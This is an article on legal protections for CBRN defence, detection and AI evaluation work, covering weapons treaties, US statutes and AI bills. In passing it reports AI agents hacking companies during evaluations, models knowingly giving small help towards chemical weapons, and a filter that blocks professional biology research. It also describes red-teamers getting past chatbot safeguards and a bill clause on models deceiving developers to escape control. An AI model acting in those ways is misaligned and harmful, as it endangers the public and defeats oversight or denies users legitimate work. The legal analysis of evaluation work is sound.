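# Legal exemptions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, detection and evaluation work by AI systems

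## The activities at issue and the kinds of legal protection

Weapons law has covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons for decades, but rules on what artificial intelligence (AI) may contribute to such weapons are much newer, and many are still in draft. Legislators have written bills and AI companies have written terms of use to stop AI systems from helping anyone build or use these weapons. In a survey of AI regulation, the research group Convergence Analysis (2024) describes chemical hazards as toxic chemicals such as warfare agents, biological hazards as toxins and infectious agents, radiological hazards as materials that emit ionising radiation, and nuclear hazards as materials whose fission or fusion can release tremendous energy.

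People who protect others against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons need much of the same knowledge as people who make them. A chemist looking for an antidote has to understand how the poison acts. Someone testing whether a chatbot would coach a poisoner has to ask it to. A rule that forbids AI help with CBRN weapons without exceptions can prohibit both kinds of work. Legal protection for such people is one answer, but people disagree about who should have it, on what terms, and whether it should extend to testers who deliberately elicit forbidden answers.

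Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, faced this problem when it released its model Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and diverted them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected the filter to frustrate legitimate users but used it because misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter and, by its own tests, cut the diversions by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, which leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic could narrow its filter within weeks, but a legislature would probably need much longer to narrow a statute it had drawn too broadly.

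### Why lawmakers are acting now

On June 4, 2026, the heads of three AI companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter to Congress. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NSCEB (2026), the congressional commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. The letter asks Congress to make sellers of synthetic DNA and makers of synthesis machines check requests for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. Sellers would also have to keep records. Semafor reported the letter as a call for laws to prevent the use of AI to create bioweapons, but the letter does not ask for limits on what an AI model may answer.

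The signatories still gave AI as the reason for urgency. According to their letter, AI systems now beat PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. But the signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and based their case on the trend, adding that the argument for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

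Congress already had a bill to hand. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced one in February to make screening compulsory, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum behind screening to a rare agreement between the parties on national security, to industry support for binding rules, and to biosecurity incidents. Executive policy now covers federally funded science, and the gap for everyone else is the subject of Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

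Bills that regulate AI models directly arose for different reasons. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links them to public alarm over AI and to a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. Support for DNA screening is therefore weak evidence of support for any particular restriction on AI models, or for an exemption from one.

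### Defence, detection and evaluation

Defence work develops protection against CBRN weapons, including vaccines, antidotes, protective equipment and decontamination. For example, a laboratory might use an AI model to help design a vaccine against a pathogen an attacker might release. The laboratory may also have to grow that pathogen because, as Anthropic points out, live vaccines require it. Other medical research can also involve methods that could be used for harm. Convergence Analysis describes how researchers took a model built to find safe drugs, which had learned to predict toxicity in order to avoid it, and made it seek toxicity instead. In under six hours, the model listed 40,000 harmful molecules, including known nerve agents.

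Researchers themselves do not always know whether their work is defensive or offensive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

Detection work uses sensors, disease surveillance or the screening of DNA orders to find CBRN materials or attacks. A DNA seller whose software flags an order containing part of a dangerous virus is doing detection work. The simplest screening needs little more than a list of known threats to compare orders against. But from October 13, 2026, sellers will be expected under a federal standard to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*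 (Ram, 2026). A screener then has to predict which unfamiliar sequences would cause harm, and the same prediction would be useful to a weapon designer. *Gene Synthesis Screening Letter* (Office of Rep. Julia Brownley, 2024) recommends testing screening systems by having outsiders try to order sequences of concern, but an honest tester's order looks the same to the seller as an attacker's.

A CBRN evaluation tests whether, and how much, an AI model could help someone make or use a CBRN weapon. In a simple version, one group of volunteers drafts attack plans using only the internet, a second group uses the internet and the model, and biodefence specialists grade both sets of plans. Companies act on the results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added protections against CBRN misuse as a precaution, because the model did better than earlier models on the company's evaluations. A 2023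 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, also directed the Department of Energy to develop tools for evaluating whether AI could generate outputs that represent nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

The second group of volunteers' gain over the first is called uplift, meaning the extra success a person has with the model compared with other available sources. The term is used in different ways, and the differences could matter in a statute. Anthropic's post on Fable 5 defines significant uplift as capabilities that a malicious actor could find nowhere else. Its report on misuse measures how much more harm someone did with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. A model that condensed a month of library reading into an afternoon would provide uplift by the report's measure, but perhaps none by the post's definition.

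A hazardous output is an answer that would give real help towards a CBRN weapon. Most answers on dangerous subjects do not qualify. The name of the virus that causes smallpox, for example, is in any encyclopaedia. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, including giving answers it would normally refuse to give. Evaluators need it because a refusal shows only that a safeguard held on that occasion. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that two of its models, in certain computer-use settings, had knowingly given small amounts of support to efforts towards chemical weapons (Axios, *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, 2026). The company discovered this through new evaluations designed to look for it.

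Evaluation is the hardest of these activities to reconcile with a ban, because an evaluator who wants to know the worst a model can do is measuring the hazardous output itself. A vaccine team may also handle hazardous information, but as a step towards making a vaccine.

### Three cases

The law treats people very differently according to their position, and three imaginary parties help to show how.

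A contractor is building a nerve-agent detector for a government. Its engineers ask an AI model how such agents behave in air and which harmless chemicals set off false alarms. Eventually they also need to know what their sensor would miss, information that would interest an attacker. The contractor has a written contract and an agency that can vouch for its purpose.

The AI company is testing a model it has not yet released. It can switch off the safeguards or train a version that does not refuse, and it wrote the terms of use. The model produces any hazardous output on the company's own computers, at the company's request.

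The independent researcher tests a public chatbot with no contract and no special version of the model. The work consists of getting past the safeguards, so the researcher's account looks much like an abuser's. Such researchers matter because companies would otherwise assess only their own models' safety themselves. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside parties a near-final version to review for other dangers.

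### Where the prohibitions come from

Weapons law, meaning treaties and criminal statutes, applies to people whether or not they use AI. What it prohibits depends largely on the weapon and the purpose. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that in the United States, for example, a 1989 Act made it a crime to develop or possess biological agents for use as a weapon, with penalties of up to life in prison, and that the PATRIOT Act later made it easier to prosecute possession without explicit proof of that intent.

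AI-specific law focuses on what the model contributes. One bill in the Illinois General Assembly includes "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon among its catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Another bill there refers to harm that a model has "caused or materially enabled" and sets the casualty threshold at 100. These definitions are aimed at developers, so such a law would affect the AI company directly, while the contractor might notice only that a model had stopped answering.

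Company terms of use are private contracts, and the usual sanction is the loss of an account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a total that covers more than CBRN misuse. A company can act on much less evidence than a prosecutor needs. In its report on misuse, Anthropic described five cases of worrying biological research by working scientists. It said it was not asserting that any of them intended harm, but it banned their accounts. In two cases involving venoms and toxins, the stated reason was that the service was used from a region where Anthropic does not offer it, so the company did not have to decide what the research was for.

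Permission under one of these systems does not carry over to the others. Even if a defence ministry authorises the contractor's project, the chatbot may still refuse to help. The AI company can waive its own terms, but it cannot exempt its staff from the criminal law.

### Five forms of protection

Lawyers and legislators often use "exemption" loosely to cover legal protections that differ in who bears the burden of proof and in what happens when the facts are unclear.

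| Form | How it works | Who carries the burden | If the facts are doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by definition | The wording of the ban never reaches the activity | The government, which must prove every element of an offence | The accused goes free |
| Exemption | A separate clause takes the activity outside the ban altogether | Varies with the statute; the person relying on the clause may have to show that it applies | The result depends on how broadly a court reads the clause |
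| Safe harbour | People who meet stated conditions escape liability or penalties | The person seeking protection, condition by condition | One missed condition can forfeit the protection, though the government must still prove a violation |
| Affirmative defence | The accused justifies the conduct in court | The accused | The accused loses the defence |
| Licence or enforcement discretion | An authority permits the activity in advance, or decides not to pursue it | The applicant, for a licence; nobody, for discretion | The official decides |

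The phrase "for use as a weapon" in the 1989 Act is an exclusion by definition. To convict the contractor under those words, a prosecutor would have to prove that it wanted a weapon, and a plausible detector project would make that hard. The weakness is that the exclusion also protects someone who wants a weapon and lies convincingly about it.

When the law grants an exemption, disputes shift to what the exemption covers. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would exempt DNA orders that are "clearly non-hazardous", which helps ordinary laboratories but does little for a vaccine developer who needs hazardous sequences. Drafters can instead define an exemption by purpose. A proposed amendment posted by the House Rules Committee defines an AI security purpose that includes evaluating, testing and protecting against AI's potential to facilitate CBRN weapons. It treats use as exclusively for that purpose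 if no more than "an insubstantial part" serves other ends. If the contractor reused its results in a commercial pesticide sensor, its lawyers would have to guess how much reuse is insubstantial.

A safe harbour mostly settles in advance what an evaluator must do to be protected. Suppose a statute protected any evaluator who registered the test, stored the outputs securely and reported serious findings within 30 days. An AI company could assign staff to each condition and know that it was protected. An independent researcher might do careful work but lose the protection by reporting a serious finding on day 31.

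An affirmative defence lets a researcher plead a protective purpose only once the case is in court. By then, investigators may have taken the researcher's computers, and the researcher will already have legal bills. A large company can absorb that, but many individuals would sensibly drop the project, even with a good chance of winning.

Licences authorise work before it starts, provided that someone is willing to issue them. The Frontier Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would authorise a Commerce Department official to license independent organisations to assess AI companies, according to WLRN. AI companies already run private equivalents. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access for vetted organisations and a verification programme through which life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities. Anthropic argues that filters cannot reliably identify a user's intent in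 highly technical dual-use fields, so the company has to vet the user instead. This approach suits the contractor, which can provide documentation, better than a researcher working alone.

The researcher's remaining protection is mostly discretionary. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists an address for reporting ways around the company's safeguards and paid bounty programmes for finding weaknesses in its filters. Honest testers can use these channels, but a reporting address does not in itself commit the company to keeping their accounts open, and no company can prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges.

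## How weapons treaties and criminal law protect defensive purposes

Weapons law relies heavily on a purpose test, under which the same material is lawful or unlawful depending on its owner's aim. A laboratory that calibrates detectors can legitimately keep a gram of nerve agent as a reference sample, but the same gram is a chemical weapon if its owner means to poison someone with it. A prosecutor who charged a researcher with a weapons offence would therefore usually have to prove what the researcher was trying to do. Because vaccine makers need pathogens and ordinary industry uses many toxic chemicals, the law relies on this test rather than a flat ban on the materials, which would have been simpler to enforce.

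### The two conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the United Nations disarmament office, an earlier treaty had prohibited only the use of such weapons. Under Article I of the convention, member states undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins in types or amounts that they cannot justify by "prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The article names no agents. A state may keep a small amount of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it would struggle to justify keeping a tonne.

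The second part of Article I, reproduced by the National Academies Press, bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". It has no exception for protective work, so a state that builds a germ bomb to learn how to defend against one has a weaker legal case than a state that grows the germ for a vaccine. The state that built the bomb could still argue that it designed it for a test and had no hostile purpose.

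The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the purpose test into the definition of the weapon. Under Article II, which OPCW, the organisation that oversees the treaty, publishes on its website, toxic chemicals are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The types and quantities must also be consistent with those purposes. There are four permitted groups:

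- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes
- protective purposes, meaning those "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that do not depend on using a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

The condition on types and quantities gives inspectors something they can measure, since they cannot observe intent and people can lie about it. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes the condition as an objective element that protects against abuse of the intent element.

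The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what inspectors check. According to an OPCW handbook, the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is. A new poison on none of the lists, including one that an AI model designed, is a chemical weapon if someone makes it to harm people.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits even protective work with the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1. These chemicals have a history as weapons and, according to UK government (2016) guidance for industry, little or no permitted use. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a country may transfer them only to another member of the convention, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and the aggregate amount may not exceed one tonne. Production must normally take place at a single small facility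 that the government has approved. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, according to the text published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows one further approved facility to make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes. Other approved facilities may make up to 10 kg a year each for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Laboratories may also make less than 100 g a year for those purposes without declaring it, but not for protective purposes. The treaty's controls are therefore stricter for small-scale defence work than for small-scale medical research, probably because a protective programme is the easiest cover for a weapons programme. A contractor that wanted 50 g of nerve agent to calibrate a detector could not lawfully make it in an ordinary laboratory and would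 have to get it from an approved facility.

### The US criminal statutes

Both conventions bind states, but individuals and companies are subject to national law. In the United States, the relevant law is mainly Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

| Provision | Act | Mental state | What protects defensive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a), biological weapons | Developing, producing, acquiring or possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or assisting a foreign state or organisation to do so | Knowledge, plus a purpose that is not peaceful | "For use as a weapon" covers only purposes other than prophylactic, protective, bona fide research or other peaceful ones |
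| Section 175(b), unjustified possession | Possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify | Knowledge; the prosecutor need not prove a plan to harm anyone | A reasonable justification from the same list of purposes |
| Sections 229 and 229F, chemical weapons | Developing, producing, possessing, transferring or using a chemical weapon, or assisting any person "in any way" to do so | Knowledge | The definition of a chemical weapon leaves out chemicals intended for permitted purposes; a separate exemption covers agencies and authorised persons |
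| Section 842(p), weapons information | Teaching or demonstrating how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Intent that the information serve a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends such a crime | No separate exception; honest teaching lacks the mental state |

The U.S. *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990) created section 175, implemented the biological convention and declared that Congress did not intend to restrict peaceful research. Originally, "for use as a weapon" did not include work for protective or other peaceful purposes. In 2001 Congress redefined the phrase to include work for any purpose that is not peaceful. It also added the possession offence in section 175(b), under which someone who keeps a toxin out of curiosity, with no plan to poison anyone, could face up to ten years in prison.

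In a criminal trial under section 175(a), the government must disprove a peaceful purpose, but in a civil case it does not always have to. The 1990 Act also let the government seize biological agents that have no apparent peaceful justification, or get a court order against the work. In those proceedings a protective purpose is an affirmative defence, so the owner must prove the purpose and show that the type and quantity are reasonable for it. A laboratory with a valid defence to a criminal charge could still lose its samples because of poor records.

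For some materials, Congress made legality depend on official permission rather than purpose. Section 175c makes it a crime to produce or possess the smallpox virus except by or under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. A vaccine developer who made the virus without that authority would commit this crime even with good motives. Under section 175b, a person who knowingly possesses certain listed agents without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* makes it a crime to develop or possess a radiological weapon "without lawful authority".

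The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* exempts government agencies and authorised persons who keep, transfer or receive a chemical weapon "pending destruction of the weapon", but the exemption does not cover developing or producing one. The statute also protects an otherwise blameless person who tries to seize or destroy a weapon in an emergency. These provisions suit the disposal of old stockpiles, but they would give little protection to a contractor building a detector, even if an agency had authorised the contractor in writing.

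The definitions in section 229F protect that contractor. The U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons* (2011) closely follows Article II of the convention, including the requirement that a protective purpose be directly related to protection. Each violation can also lead to a civil penalty of up to $100,000. To obtain that penalty, the Attorney General needs to show only that the violation more likely than not occurred, but the definition of a chemical weapon stays the same.

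Section 842(p) comes closest to covering what a chatbot does, because it applies to information. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces it to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, when a recipe for a similar bomb appeared on the internet within hours. The proposal took three Congresses to pass, partly because of concerns about free speech. The Supreme Court had held in *Brandenburg* that a law may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends imminent crime and is likely to cause it. During the Senate debate, Senator Orrin Hatch pointed out that explosives manufacturers legitimately teach people to make explosives.

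The final text, section 842(p) of the U.S. Code, applies to such teachers only if they act with intent or knowledge, so carelessness is not enough. A chemistry lecturer who explains how nerve agents work does not violate it if a student later uses the lesson in an attack, unless the lecturer intended that use or knew of the student's plan. A lecturer with that intent or knowledge could receive up to 20 years in prison.

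### Whether an evaluator develops a weapon or assists anyone

The contractor from the earlier example is in a fairly strong position. Asking an AI model how nerve agents behave in air involves no toxic chemical, so the question alone is not a section 229 offence. Once the contractor obtains real agent to test its sensor, it needs a protective purpose and a quantity consistent with that purpose. Its contract is good evidence of the purpose, but would not protect it from liability if the contractor held far more agent than any sensor test could use.

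The AI company's legal position depends on what "develop" means. Section 175(a) concerns biological agents, toxins and delivery systems, and section 229 requires a chemical, a munition or equipment. If the company's unreleased model writes out a workable method for producing a pathogen, that text is none of these things, so the physical element of both offences is missing.

This argument is open to challenge because, in ordinary English, designing something is part of developing it, and both statutes also punish attempts and conspiracies. A prosecutor might present the design as an early step towards the weapon. But an attempt charge would normally require proof that the company meant to complete the offence, and a company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous has no such aim. Purpose is therefore the more important missing element.

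The company would lose the first argument if it tested the model's method in a laboratory, because it would then possess a physical agent. A research purpose might still protect it under section 175, but the rules on registration and smallpox would apply whatever its motives.

"Assist" is easier to deal with, because there has to be someone to assist, and in a properly run evaluation nobody who receives the answer is making a weapon. The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) refers to knowingly assisting "a foreign state or any organization" with a biological weapon. Section 229 covers assisting any person, but only if that person is violating the ban on chemical weapons. The general federal rule on aiding and abetting also requires an offence to aid.

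Section 842(p) is a closer fit because some evaluations teach people about weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in which people with limited scientific training planned imaginary attacks. The organisers gave each participant a fictional attacker's history and motives, and a scenario meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Some participants had a model to help them.

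The organisers arranged for people to receive weapons information and write attack plans with it, but they lacked the criminal mental state because they wanted to measure the model and understood the participants to be doing an exercise. If one participant had secretly been planning a real attack, section 842(p) would still require proof that the organisers intended the attack or knew of the plan. This analysis would not depend on how much the model helped. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, but section 842(p) covers information about making a weapon "in whole or in part" and sets no minimum level of usefulness.

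An independent researcher who gets past a public chatbot's safeguards is in much the same legal position as the company. The researcher has no physical agent, is not helping a weapon maker, and receives information without passing it on. Publishing the chatbot's answer would be distribution, but a conviction under section 842(p) would still require either intent or knowledge of a recipient's criminal plan. In practice, the two differ in the evidence they can offer, because the company can produce a test plan and the names of the staff who approved it, while the researcher may have only a chat log full of requests for weapons information.

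### Where the purpose test runs out

The conventions deal with false claims of purpose partly by looking at quantities, which does not work well for information. An attacker needs only one copy of a good protocol, and an evaluator may need to see the same answer an attacker would want, so the amount of information does not show whether someone is testing or preparing an attack. A hazardous output can fit in an email, and governments have hidden weapons programmes behind claims of defensive purpose even when there were physical stocks to count.

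These laws also apply to persons. Section 229F defines a person to include individuals, companies, US states and foreign governments, and the Congressional Research Service reads "any person" in section 842(p) as any individual or non-governmental legal entity. An AI model fits neither definition. If a public chatbot helped a real attacker, a prosecutor would have to find a human or a company with the necessary mental state, and the company would often know nothing about the conversation. This gives legislators a reason to regulate models directly, but a law that simply banned certain outputs would remove the mental-state requirement that currently protects evaluators.

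Existing statutes arguably make AI-specific exemptions unnecessary. Congress has already made purpose or criminal intent central to the main offences, and an evaluator acting in good faith has neither a hostile purpose nor criminal intent. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, accept much of this argument. They regard testing an AI system as "fundamentally different from actually developing biological weapons" and think that good-faith evaluation should not count as assistance.

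They still want the government to say so explicitly. Without guidance, they argue, researchers who try to elicit a model's biological-weapons abilities might fear prison for assisting in the design of a weapon, and might avoid legitimate work. Their immediate concern is an export regulation that bars Americans from providing services they know "may assist or benefit" biological weapons work, which is looser wording than that of section 175. They do not identify any evaluation that was abandoned for this reason, so how much this fear deters research is unknown.

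For tests that produce only text, the argument from purpose is strong under sections 175, 229 and 842(p), but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to run the test. A company lawyer who thinks prosecution very unlikely may still advise against the test when the maximum sentence is life, and an independent researcher may have no lawyer to ask. The Justice Department could reduce the doubt by publishing guidance on these statutes, although a later administration could withdraw it. An express exemption would last longer, but if Congress protected only registered evaluators, a court might infer that it meant to leave everyone else unprotected.

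## What AI laws and bills forbid and what they leave out

Searches of American bills and statutes have found none that both forbids AI systems to give CBRN help and expressly exempts defence, detection or evaluation work under a government contract, though such a law may exist in some state or abroad. An exemption is rarely needed, because hardly any AI law forbids CBRN help. Most of these laws instead require the largest developers to assess and manage the risk that their models will contribute to a catastrophe, a duty that does not fall on users such as vaccine makers.

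### Banning outputs or regulating developers

Suppose a statute fined a company $1 million each time its AI model generated instructions for a CBRN weapon. A company that put 1,000 questions to an unreleased model and got such instructions 40 times would owe $40 million, even if nobody outside its laboratory had seen them. A competitor that never tested its model would owe nothing unless a customer happened to elicit the same instructions and somebody noticed. A company would break the law whenever a test elicited the instructions, so not testing would be the cheapest policy. Laws on child abuse imagery already put people who test image generators in a similar position.

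Small changes in the statute's wording would change who is liable for testing. If it covered only answers that reach the public, the company could test freely on its own computers. An independent researcher who got a hazardous output from a public chatbot would still cause a violation, and the company, which would be liable, would have a strong reason to close the researcher's account. If the ban covered users instead, the researcher would be the offender. Adding "knowingly" might not help, since an evaluator knows what kind of answer the questions are meant to produce. Only a requirement of harmful intent would restore the protection that evaluators have under weapons law.

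A company breaks laws on developers' risk management by failing to publish a safety plan, ignoring the plan it published, or concealing an incident. These laws do not penalize any single answer from a model. Companies comply with them by testing their models, so an exemption for testing would make little sense. However, a company that meets the requirements may still lawfully release a dangerous model, unless the law also gives someone the power to stop the release.

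### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American example of a law on developers. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the largest of these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 shares its casualty and damage thresholds, and the phrase "expert-level assistance", with Illinois's SB 315, described earlier.

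SB 53 excludes some risks from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, repeats these exclusions almost word for word. One exclusion covers information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Another covers "lawful activity of the Federal Government", which is the closest these texts come to an exemption for CBRN defence.

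That phrase lets a developer leave a risk out of its calculations, but it does not authorize anyone to do anything. Because it covers only "lawful" activity, anything the weapons statutes forbid stays forbidden. It does not mention contractors. A firm building a nerve-agent detector for an agency could argue that its project is federal activity, but a court could just as easily limit the phrase to the agency itself. State laboratories and companies selling sensors to hospitals would probably fall outside it.

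The answer would matter mainly if a legislature copied the wording into a ban. Drafters often borrow from existing statutes, and in a ban this phrase would help determine what is illegal, a purpose it was not written for.

The exclusion for public information also has a gap, because it covers information but not help. A model that explains why an experiment failed may use only facts from textbooks, yet its coaching is more useful than the textbooks. Under SB 53, this coaching could still count as expert-level assistance. Under the FRONTIER Act, the test is instead whether the assistance itself is "not publicly available". Unlike the exclusion for information, that test does not disregard help from other AI models, so once one company's public chatbot gave the same coaching, a rival could argue that its own model added nothing new.

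California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to a prohibition. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, including mass casualties from a CBRN weapon. It would also have barred them from using such a model themselves, except for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. The near-ban made an exemption for testing necessary, but the one in the bill covered only the developer.

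SB 1047 exempted developers from its requirements to the extent that those requirements strictly conflicted with a developer's contract with a federal body, and SB 53 has a similar clause. A contract to build a detector would rarely create such a conflict, because it would have to require something the statute forbade or forbid something the statute required, such as publishing details that an agency had classified.

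New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version New York settled on in 2026 is closer to California's SB 53. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, groups RAISE with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 as closely related state statutes on frontier safety.

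The other Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published safety documents. It would ban nothing and add little supervision. The shield would not cover a researcher who had warned about a model, because the researcher is not a developer. Evaluators would benefit only indirectly, if developers became less nervous about what tests might reveal.

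### Contractors and researchers in other AI laws

Colorado's 2024 AI act has the clearest exemption for government contractors, although the act does not deal with weapons. It aims to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Its duties do not apply to work under, or in connection with, a contract with the Department of Commerce, the Department of Defense or NASA, unless the system helps decide who gets a job or a home.

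Colorado's wording would suit the detector contractor much better than "lawful activity of the Federal Government". It explicitly covers contractors, and "in connection with" probably reaches subcontractors too. A list of agencies is easy to apply, but Colorado's is incomplete as a model for a CBRN exemption. It omits the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Department of Health and Human Services, which pays for much of the work on vaccines and antidotes.

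The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work, including private contractors. If a contractor also sold its detector software to fire brigades, it would lose the exclusion for that use. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This second exclusion covers an AI company's work on an unreleased model.

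The same Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, list CBRN risks among those providers should consider. The Act otherwise does not regulate pre-market testing, and it does not give outside researchers any right to bypass a released chatbot's safeguards.

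| Law or bill | Duty or ban | CBRN wording | Government carve-out | Testing carve-out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, plus safety duties | Creation or use of a CBRN weapon that causes mass casualties | Gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract | Developer may still train and reasonably evaluate the model | Vetoed, September 2024 |
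| California SB 53 | Duty to publish and follow a risk framework and to report incidents | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Leaves out risk from lawful federal activity; gives way to conflicting federal contracts | Giving a third party access mainly for evaluation is not deployment | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado AI act | Duty to guard against discrimination | None | Most work under contracts with three federal bodies | Research and testing before release, except in real-world conditions | Passed in 2024; start later postponed to June 2026 |
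| EU AI Act | Mostly duties, with bans on a few practices | CBRN risks appear in the recitals | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Research and testing before release, except in real-world conditions | In force since 2024, with duties phased in |
| FRONTIER Act | Duties, plus a federal power to suspend a model | Assistance "not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN weapon | Leaves out risk from lawful federal activity | Giving a third party access mainly for evaluation is not deployment | House bill, not passed |

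### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It is the most detailed of the federal proposals on evaluation. It would require developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a risk framework, including how they assess each model for dangerous capabilities and how they use third parties to check. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

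Two clauses make exceptions for testing. Under the first, giving an outsider access to a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it does not count as deployment, so the AI company need not publish the report that accompanies a release. "Primary purpose" is a looser standard than the near-exclusive purpose required in the amendment posted by the House Rules Committee. Under the second, a company must normally report within 72 hours if a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but it need not report such behaviour if it occurred in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

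The bill gives no such relief for loss of control or for real harm. That limit looks sensible after the Hugging Face hack, which began in an OpenAI evaluation. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the test. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding. An exemption for everything that happens in an evaluation would have excused OpenAI and Anthropic from reporting these incidents.

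The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It could see the developer's unredacted records and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

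In return, the licensed evaluator would get a generous immunity. Suppose an evaluator approves a company's protections against biological misuse, and an attacker later uses the company's model to kill 60 people. The victims' families could sue the evaluator only if they had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused the deaths or injuries. An evaluator that had followed the bill's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

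This protects an evaluator that misses a danger, but does much less for one that deliberately looks for dangers. The U.S. House of Representatives text covers "claims for loss" resulting from a catastrophe, which are civil claims, and does not mention criminal prosecution. It also would not stop the developer from suing over a leaked trade secret. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The bill therefore gives evaluators good reason to elicit a model's most dangerous capabilities but does not expressly permit them to do so.

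Specialists may have less legal protection. A licensed evaluator with little knowledge of virology could subcontract the CBRN tests to a biosecurity consultancy. The consultancy would take on all the evaluator's obligations for that work and "stand in the place of" the evaluator, which might mean that it shares the evaluator's immunity. But the immunity clause requires a licence, and a consultancy might not have one. Congress could settle the point by adding subcontractors to the clause, but independent researchers would still have no immunity.

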